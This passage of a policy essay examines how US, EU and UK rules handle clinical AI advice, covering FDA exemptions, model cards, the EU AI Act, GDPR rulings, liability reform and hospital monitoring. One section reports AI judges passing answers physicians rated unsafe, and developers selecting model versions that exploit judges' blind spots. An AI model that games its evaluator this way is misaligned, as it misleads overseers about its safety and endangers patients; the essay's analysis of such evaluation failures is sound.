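The review criterion, the last on the list, makes the clinician's check a substitute for the regulator's. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

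- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs as input, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The agency expects this even if the algorithm is complex or secret, so an opaque model can qualify in principle. A developer can also take a different approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for the advice.

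The same disclosures can let a doctor check one tool's advice but hardly help her check another's. In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure names the guideline it follows and describes how the patient's details match the criteria, so a doctor can look up the guideline and confirm the match. If a neural network instead found its own patterns in thousands of records, she could use a summary of those records and of the network's average accuracy to judge its general performance, but not to check its answer for a particular patient. The FDA says developers may need to do usability testing, but it doesn't ask them to show that the disclosures help clinicians reject more of the wrong advice.

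The 2026 guidance is also less demanding than the 2022 version. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the earlier disclosure requirements as virtually impossible to meet. Developers can now give a more general summary, and the FDA warns them against overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with proprietary algorithms but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores without proper validation could harm patients.

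### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to limit the exemption. It argues that people rely more on software when they have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review criterion, however much the developer discloses. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as her weight and blood pressure may avoid FDA review, but it would need review if it predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device, which seems to include alerts like Epic's.

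In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only evidence on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That article is weak evidence, but several experiments have found that doctors follow wrong advice. Those experiments don't particularly support drawing the line at urgency, though, since the doctors in Qazi's study were not rushed and still did worse with flawed advice. If the FDA's line is in the wrong place, it is probably because the agency expects too much of doctors who aren't in a hurry.

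In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single answer rather than a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other non-device criteria. For instance, a tool may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Cooley reads this as allowing such software to count as a non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger's reading is closer to the text. They say the software still fails the criterion, and the FDA is choosing not to regulate it, a choice it could reverse.

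This tolerance depends on the software being right about the alternatives. If it wrongly rules out a brain bleed and names only migraine, the doctor sees no list that might have reminded her of the bleed. But lists have their own risks. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often when it listed five possible diagnoses.

### Why the review test misses most radiology AI

Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well a radiologist can review its reasoning. The FDA's examples include software that distinguishes strokes caused by clots from those caused by bleeding. The bleed detector in the stroke case would need authorisation even if it came with a perfect explanation. The review criterion does not affect the legal status of most authorised AI devices, because they analyse images.

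Two very similar products can differ in whether they need FDA review. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis may avoid review, but not if the software also measures something on the image.

For devices, the FDA relies on its own assessment of the evidence rather than the clinician's ability to review the advice. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures in 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA publishes a summary for each cleared device that usually covers its intended use, the earlier product it resembles and some of the testing.

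These summaries often leave out what a hospital would most want to know. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined the public documents for 692 devices:

| Information | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance studies | 46.1% |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% |
| Race or ethnicity of the people studied | 3.6% |
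| Link to a scientific publication on safety and effectiveness | 1.9% |

A later audit, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored 1,012 devices out of 17 for disclosure and found an average of 3.3. Manufacturers' confidential submissions may contain information missing from the public summaries, so the FDA may have seen more than these audits could. But a hospital that treats mostly elderly patients often can't tell from the public record whether anyone tested the tool on people their age. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, the American Medical Association has backed an FDA draft guidance that would improve labelling and the reporting of validation results.

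### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Language models are harder to test than bleed detectors because a doctor can ask one almost anything. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. By then, hundreds of thousands of clinicians were using a language-model assistant. Two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists have received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains.

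On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers.

The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. One is what the software does, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels:

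| Level of activity | What it might mean in the stroke case |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | The software gives a 30% chance of a bleed |
| Action-directing | It tells the physician not to give t-PA |
| Action-taking under a professional's supervision | It cancels the t-PA order while a physician watches |
| Fully autonomous | It cancels the order by itself |

The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the stroke case, they would be severe at every level.

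The FDA sensibly acknowledges that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. But it would still treat a bare risk score differently from a strongly worded recommendation, even though a score can determine what happens to a patient if a hospital attaches a rule to it, such as the survival cut-off for ECMO in the earlier hypothetical case.

The paper also suggests assessing generative AI somewhat as medical boards assess physicians. Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet, and the FDA says generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to be tested that way either (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Instead, a manufacturer would first test the finished product against benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A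 US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options for the second stage, including tests on old patient data, "shadow" use in which the software's output does not affect care, and randomised trials for some products.

Models differ from physicians in two ways that weaken the comparison. An examiner can assume that a trainee who correctly answers difficult questions about X-rays has looked at the images, but Sadanandan and Behzadan's study shows that this assumption is unsafe for a model. A model could therefore pass a benchmark with answers that have little to do with the patient, which makes the second stage much more important. The underlying model can also change overnight, unlike a qualified doctor, because the company that supplies it can alter it without the device manufacturer's involvement.

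The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade may also be worse than it sounds, because using a tool can distort the records that hospitals would use to monitor it.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. One of the more detailed is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems. The Chamber supports the two axes but says that manufacturers and FDA reviewers couldn't place a device on them consistently. It wants clear criteria and worked examples, and it worries that a small difference in classification could lead to very different obligations. It would also rather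 test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, than certify a general "competency". Testing by task seems right whatever the interests of the Chamber's members, since a model's skill at one task is poor evidence of its skill at another. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects its members' patients and still supports innovation.

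Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under current law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, although monitoring might require new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Manufacturers may wait a long time to find out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019. It also says the new discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools count as devices, so that paper may never affect some of the assistants that doctors use most.

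### Model information in hospital record systems

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record systems. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified systems, because using them helps avoid cuts in Medicare payments. ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the requirements for decision support in these systems. It required record-system companies to give users a plain-language description, known in the industry as a model card, of each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the contents, including who developed and funded the tool, its purpose, the uses that are out of scope, and the data its developers used to train and test it.

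The rule covered tools that came with a certified product, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It therefore applied to a sepsis model built into the record system but not to an assistant on a doctor's phone. It also covered tools the FDA does not oversee, which have no public device summary.

These requirements are about to end. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025, and the American Hospital Association asked it to keep them, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and removes 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says that the rule still removes all the model-card requirements, along with a duty to manage the risks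 of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, and the old duties formally apply until then.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the cut, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It later relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. These reports are plausible, since a doctor with a patient in front of her is unlikely to read about training data. But hospital staff choose the tools and set the alert thresholds, so low use by clinicians is a poor reason to withdraw the information from hospitals. A single staff member who reads a model card once can notice that a tool predicts cost instead of illness.

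Companies can still publish model cards voluntarily, and a hospital can demand one in its contract. A large hospital system will probably get what it asks for, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff who know what to ask for.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act classifies most diagnostic software as high-risk because European device law already requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Two of the Act's articles directly concern clinicians' ability to check the software's advice.

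Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer (usually the hospital) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and its known risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover the training data and how well the system performs for particular groups of patients. Developers must describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain an output, but the article does not require the model itself to be interpretable.

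Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, and overriding or stopping it. The article also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which is unusual in legislation. Awareness may not help much, since even the doctors in Qazi's study, who had AI training, followed some of the flawed advice. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong advice that overseers must catch.

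Neither article yet applies to medical devices. Under the original Act, both would have applied to AI in such products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would apply only through device law.

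### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected an argument similar to one a hospital might make, that these limits don't apply to advisory software because a doctor makes the final decision.

A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the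 lender wouldn't know how it was calculated.

The ruling concerned contracts, and how far it applies to medicine is unsettled. It could well apply to the ECMO case. If doctors refuse the treatment to everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, they draw strongly on the prediction, and it affects the patient very seriously. A radiologist who reads a scan herself and also considers an algorithm's flag relies on the algorithm much less than the lender did.

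Many cases would fall in between. Radiologists who accept most of a tool's flags, as those in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study did, might have reached the same conclusions without it. A court would want to know how often the flag changed the result, but few hospitals record this. The patient would have a stronger argument that the software made the decision if the human check proved weak.

If a medical score counted as an automated decision, the GDPR would allow it only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient could also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract, the Court held that this requires an intelligible explanation of how the company used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula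 is not enough.

### Who learns what

| Rule | Regulator | Hospital | Clinician | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for devices | Full submission | Public summary and labelling | Labelling | Public summary, if she looks for it |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Usually nothing | Whatever the developer supplies | Purpose, inputs, method, validation and facts about the patient | Nothing |
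| ONC model cards, until 28 December 2026 | Evidence for certification | Model card | The same card, on screen or through a link | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, once it applies to devices | Technical documentation | Detailed instructions | Means of interpreting and overriding the output | Usually nothing directly |
| GDPR, if a score counts as a decision | Information on request | No specific right | No specific right | An explanation of her own result |

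The regulator usually gets the most detail, but that detail is about the product rather than any individual patient. Of the regimes in the table, only the GDPR could entitle a patient to an explanation of her own result, and she would normally ask for it after the decision, too late to help her doctor avoid a mistake. The FDA's exemption comes closest to requiring useful information about the individual case for the doctor making the decision, but it doesn't cover images or urgent decisions, and the recommendations under it are not binding.

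### What developers have good reason to keep secret

A company may spend years collecting data, paying experts to label it and running trials. If it had to publish the resulting model, a competitor could copy it for almost nothing, and fewer companies would pay to develop new ones. Interpretable models are the easiest to copy, so a strict disclosure rule could push developers towards complex models, which are the hardest to check.

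Secrecy can also protect patients, because a trained model can sometimes reveal information about the people in its training data. This was the concern with Scotland's admission score. Some manufacturers have little to disclose, because they build on another company's language model and don't know much about its training.

Confidential disclosure partly addresses this. Under the FDA's discussion paper, a language model's developer could voluntarily file information with the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling similarly requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. These arrangements help the regulator or judge find problems, but they don't give the details to a radiologist who disagrees with a flag.

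Developers have a much stronger case for keeping code, model weights and patients' records secret than for withholding what the model predicts, which inputs it uses, which patients they tested it on and how often it was wrong. A company can tell hospitals that its sepsis model uses antibiotic orders without revealing how much weight the model gives them.

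## What would keep AI advice open to challenge?

Disclosure rules help patients only if somebody can use the information to find mistakes, and a doctor who finds one must also feel free to act on it. Most proposals for reform deal mainly with one of these problems:

| Proposal | Does it reduce the pressure to follow AI? | Does it make the AI's mistakes easier to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals test and monitor their tools | A little, because doctors can cite the results | Yes, across many patients |
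| Doctors read some cases without AI | Yes, in those cases | Yes, slowly |
| The law protects documented overrides | Yes | A little, if somebody reads the reasons |
| Manufacturers pay for harm from defective AI | Not by itself, and it could add to the pressure | Indirectly, by giving them a reason to look |
| Tools give information instead of recommendations | Probably | Sometimes |
| AI works without a human check where the check adds nothing | Yes, because the doctor no longer decides | No, so the hospital has to look for them |

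### Testing by hospitals

Before relying on a tool, a hospital can run it silently on real patients, without showing doctors the output. Staff later compare the output with what turned out to be wrong with each patient.

An AI model's results can differ a lot between hospitals. Emory, for instance, needed a much higher alert threshold than Michigan for Epic's rebuilt sepsis model to catch the same share of cases. With Michigan's threshold, Emory's staff would have faced many more alarms. Testing the model required an agreed definition of sepsis, records of more than 200,000 visits and researchers to analyse them, which would be hard for a small hospital to provide.

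A written answer is harder to test than a sepsis score because there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, far more than clinicians could review. Developers therefore use a second model, called an AI judge, to grade the first model's writing.

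These judges can be poor substitutes for clinicians. In an evaluation of software that gives advice about children's care, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three AI note-takers, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. Suppose five of 100 notes are unsafe, and a judge passes all five and wrongly fails five others. It agrees with the clinicians on 90 of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. A developer that keeps whichever version its judge scores highest may select for the mistakes the judge overlooks.

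Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with the old one on cases not used to develop it, with assessors who don't know which version produced each output. This takes a lot of clinicians' time, and they may disagree. In one audit, three urologists applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

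### Monitoring errors and overrides

A hospital can easily count how often doctors override a tool, but the count is hard to interpret. As with the blood-clot detector, a falling rate may mean either that doctors have good reason to trust the tool or that they have stopped checking it.

A hospital could estimate what share of the flags its radiologists accepted were false by checking a random sample. Other radiologists would read those scans without seeing the software's answer or the original report. If 20 of 100 sampled flags were false, the true share would probably be between 13% and 29%. A hundred extra readings is little work for a hospital that relies on the software thousands of times a year.

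All-clears take much more work to check, because so few of them are wrong. Hospitals will mostly learn of misses when patients come back ill, so they have to keep the software's outputs long enough to look them up. The EU AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months and to report serious incidents, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). That minimum is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

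Somebody also has to act on bad results. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance what results would make them withdraw a new version of a tool. This seems wise, because staff who depend on the tool will find reasons to keep it.

In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, on the grounds that flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The hospitals' argument isn't very convincing, because they can use their records of what happened to patients to count a model's errors without seeing inside it. But developers can compare results from many hospitals and change the software, so it would make sense for hospitals to count and report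 errors and for developers to investigate them.

### Reading some cases without AI

A hospital could also have radiologists read a random sample of scans, say 5%, without AI. It could then compare results with and without the software, and its radiologists would keep practising reading scans unaided. Their reports on these scans would give researchers diagnoses that the AI had not influenced.

If the AI is good, having radiologists read some scans without it will leave some patients worse off. Suppose a programme screening 100,000 women had two radiologists read 5,000 of the mammograms without AI. Based on the MASAI trial's figures, screening would find about seven fewer cancers among those 5,000 women, and about one more woman would have a cancer diagnosed between screenings. The difference in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, and some of the seven undetected cancers might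 never have caused harm. The programme would also lose about a twentieth of the reading time that AI saves.

The comparison would also be slow. If a hospital uses a tool on 50,000 patients a year and 1% have the disease, a 5% reserve will include only about 25 patients who have it. Several hospitals would have to pool their cases to learn much about sensitivity within a year.

It is less clear whether a small reserve would preserve skill. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of physicians, 88% were concerned about skill loss. The Polish colonoscopy doctors were still doing some procedures without AI when their detection rate fell, so occasional practice may not be enough.

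Hospitals that routinely reserve cases for reading without AI are hard to find. One way to make the idea more acceptable is to delay the AI's answer instead of withholding it. The radiologist records her own opinion on the reserved scans before seeing the software's answer, so every patient still benefits from both. This takes more reading time, and she may read less carefully if she knows that help is coming. It also reduces the pressure to follow the AI, because jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

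### Protecting doctors who override AI

On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that the legal risk is real.

Such laws might change fewer decisions than the AMA hopes, because habit and trust in the software would remain. In the small experiment with fake AI results on chest X-rays, radiologists accepted most of the incorrect flags even when they believed nobody would keep a record of the flags.

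A broad shield could also protect a radiologist who dismissed a flag without looking at the scan again. A narrower law could protect a doctor only if she recorded at the time a patient-specific reason for disagreeing. It could also protect the disagreement without excusing a careless reading. In the stroke case, the patient could still call an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, but couldn't rely on the flag alone to prove negligence. The radiologist would then be in roughly the same legal position as one who had worked without AI.

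Writing down reasons takes time. The tool described earlier produces 891 false flags for every 10,000 patients, so a one-minute note on each would take about 15 hours. Busy doctors might paste the same sentence into every record, and a court would then struggle to tell a considered override from a careless one. But if the notes were honest, the hospital or the manufacturer could also look for patterns in them.

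When a doctor wrongly rejects good AI advice, the patient can't sue over a defective product, because the software worked. If the law also shields the doctor, the patient may get no compensation. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the hospital pay, which would protect the doctor but not save the health system any money.

### Making manufacturers and hospitals pay

The AMA has argued for some time that physicians alone should not be responsible for AI's mistakes. Law360 reported an earlier dispute in which the Federation of State Medical Boards put liability on the physician, while the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld wanted it shared. Glenn Cohen, one of the scholars behind the eight scenarios, was surprised by the Federation's emphasis and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly.

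In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises its argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's losses from a claim.

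The November policy turns this into a list of laws the AMA wants. According to Bettelheim, they would:

- protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data
- make hospitals, insurers and others liable for harmful errors if they require physicians to use a particular product.

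The rule about required use is probably the easiest to defend. A radiologist whose hospital runs every scan through a bleed detector didn't choose the software and can't switch it off. The rule would also give the hospital a reason to test a tool before requiring it. The protection for intended use has a weakness, because the manufacturer writes the description of that use and could make it so narrow that most doctors fall outside it.

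Protecting doctors who follow AI could also make them less willing to challenge it. As explained earlier, overriding is legally safer only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds R ÷ (R + F), where R is the risk of losing a lawsuit after overriding correct advice and F the risk after following wrong advice. Suppose that R is 60% and F is 50%, and that each kind of protection halves the risk it covers:

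| Law | R | F | How sure she must be that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Protects following AI | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| Protects overriding AI | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Protects both | 30% | 25% | 55% |

If a legislature protected doctors only when they follow AI advice, they would be under more pressure to agree with it. If it protected them only when they override the advice, a doctor could be legally safer rejecting advice she thought was probably right. Protecting both choices leaves the balance of legal risk unchanged but gives her less to fear from either, so her medical judgement should count for more. The AMA is therefore right to ask for both protections.

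### The "liability sink" and British law

The Medical Protection Society, which supports more than 300,000 health-care professionals worldwide, makes a similar case in Britain. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that doctors could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for defects they did not create and may not have been able to detect. The society helps its members with negligence claims, so it has an interest in manufacturers paying more of those claims.

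It gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a family doctor follows an AI recommendation to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and a week later the patient needs surgery for internal bleeding. In the other, AI clears a chest X-ray, and the reassured radiologist misses a lung cancer that another reader later finds on the same image. The society wants the manufacturer to share liability in both cases but doesn't say that the doctors should escape it.

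The obstacle is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The Act mainly covers physical goods. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law, took a similar view in a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. It said the Act would cover AI built into a product such as a smart fridge but not, in essence, AI supplied on its own, according to Phillips (2026) in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. On that view, strict liability might cover an algorithm that came inside a scanner but not one that the hospital bought separately.

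The draft statement presents the law as a whole as less worrying than Medical Protection does. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the statement as an attempt to reassure readers that the law is less uncertain than they may think, but notes that significant questions will remain until courts decide real cases. Phillips adds that the law of negligence can already divide blame between a hospital that introduced AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. She thinks somebody in the hospital's purchasing team surely owes patients and doctors a duty to assess the tool and arrange for monitoring. But nobody can predict the outcome of a case without earlier decisions, so the law's flexibility does little to reassure a doctor who fears a lawsuit.

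Reform is not imminent. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability, and the medicines regulator has asked for evidence on how to divide responsibility for AI. The health department told Pulse (2026) that it would review Medical Protection's recommendations and that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on liability.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone much further. EU countries must adopt its new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Medical Protection, which wants Britain to borrow from it, sets out the main changes:

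- Software counts as a product, including AI supplied on its own.
- A company can be liable for an unsafe update, or for how a system changes after sale.
- A company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, provided that it is at least probable.

The ban on contractual limits addresses a real practice. The Law Society of Ireland told Irish regulators that AI suppliers' contracts sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform (*Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance*, 2026).

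Easier proof matters most for opaque models. Suppose a bleed detector misses a patient's bleed and she can't show what went wrong inside the network. If she can show that it misses bleeds like hers far more often than its maker advertised, a court might presume it was defective. She would then get compensation without anyone having to explain the algorithm, and manufacturers would have a reason to look for such weaknesses first.

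A wrong answer doesn't prove that the software is defective, though. A detector with 90% sensitivity misses one bleed in ten even when it works as advertised, and a court may well decide that such a miss is not a defect. The radiologist who agreed with the software would then still be the obvious person to sue. The directive also doesn't help a doctor who overrides correct advice.

Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland as well, under post-Brexit arrangements. Patients injured by the same software in Belfast and Liverpool could therefore have different rights.

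Developers can reply that they don't control how doctors use their products, much as HeartWise argued that diagnosis was the doctors' job. Stricter liability would also raise insurance costs, which would be hardest on small companies and would eventually be passed on in part to customers. Medical Protection answers that placing liability on those with control has led to safer products in aviation and pharmaceuticals, which is a reasonable comparison but not evidence about diagnostic software.

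### Information instead of recommendations

A 2025 white paper supported by Medical Protection recommends that, until product liability law changes, AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations. The warfarin software might show the patient's recent blood tests and her stomach illness without suggesting a dose. The doctor could check those facts against the record and would have no recommendation to override.

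But she would lose good recommendations along with bad ones. Some information also works as a recommendation, whatever the manufacturer calls it. If every doctor knows that a score above 14 means probable sepsis, showing the number without the word "treat" changes very little.

### Dropping the human check

All these proposals assume that a clinician should keep checking the AI, but a doctor's review can add more mistakes than it removes. If an AI system is right for 97% of patients, a doctor who overturns 2% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its mistakes raises errors per 1,000 patients from 30 to about 37.

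A viewpoint in *JAMA* in August 2026 predicts that this will become normal. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, it argues that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. It predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. Its co-authors include the chief executive of Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla, who may profit if the prediction is right. Still, the experiments give the argument some support, since people working with a more accurate AI did worse on average than the AI alone.

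The best argument for dropping a useless check on AI advice is the harm it does beyond the errors it adds. It delays treatment, takes up doctors' time, gives patients a false sense of security and makes doctors answerable for mistakes they have little chance of catching. Where trials show that the check adds no benefit, removing it ends the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, because they no longer have a decision to make.

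Utah is trying a gradual version of this. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which AI from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and oversight loosens in stages:

| Patients | What the physician does |
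|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% limit. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for t-PA. Physicians who see the AI's choice before forming their own opinion may also approve some of its mistakes. The pilot tests whether a system makes few obvious errors. To show that the physician's check adds nothing, researchers would have to compare patients treated by AI alone with patients whose prescriptions a physician had checked.

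### Keeping physicians involved by law

In June 2026, the AMA resolved to seek laws under which AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician". Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) adds that the tools would need transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) goes further and proposes a model law to stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

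There are good reasons for such laws. A doctor may know something about the patient missing from the data, and the patient has someone to question. If thousands of hospitals use the same AI system, one error can affect all of their patients, whereas doctors who work independently make more varied mistakes. Removing doctors is also hard to reverse, because, as Froomkin and colleagues argue, too few experts would remain to notice a decline.

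But a law can require a doctor to be present without making her any better at catching mistakes. The AMA also represents the doctors whose work the law would protect. Its own guidance suggests a more flexible approach. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that in October 2026 the AMA released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The framework states that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and that oversight can change as the evidence does. A permanent ban on AI prescribing would be hard to reconcile with that principle, while Utah's stages follow it fairly closely.

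For tasks with serious consequences, a better law might require hospitals to show that their clinicians catch a reasonable share of the AI's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. If a hospital's clinicians fell short, it could change how it presents the AI's output, give them more time, or ask the regulator for permission to run the tool without their review. Testing clinicians' performance would require deliberately including known errors, which is expensive and would be practical only for tools that many hospitals share.

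A hospital that removes the check would depend on audits, and small audits can be slow to find errors while the AI remains in use for other patients. If reviewers examine 20 cases a week and an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of those errors in any given week and a 63% chance over five weeks.
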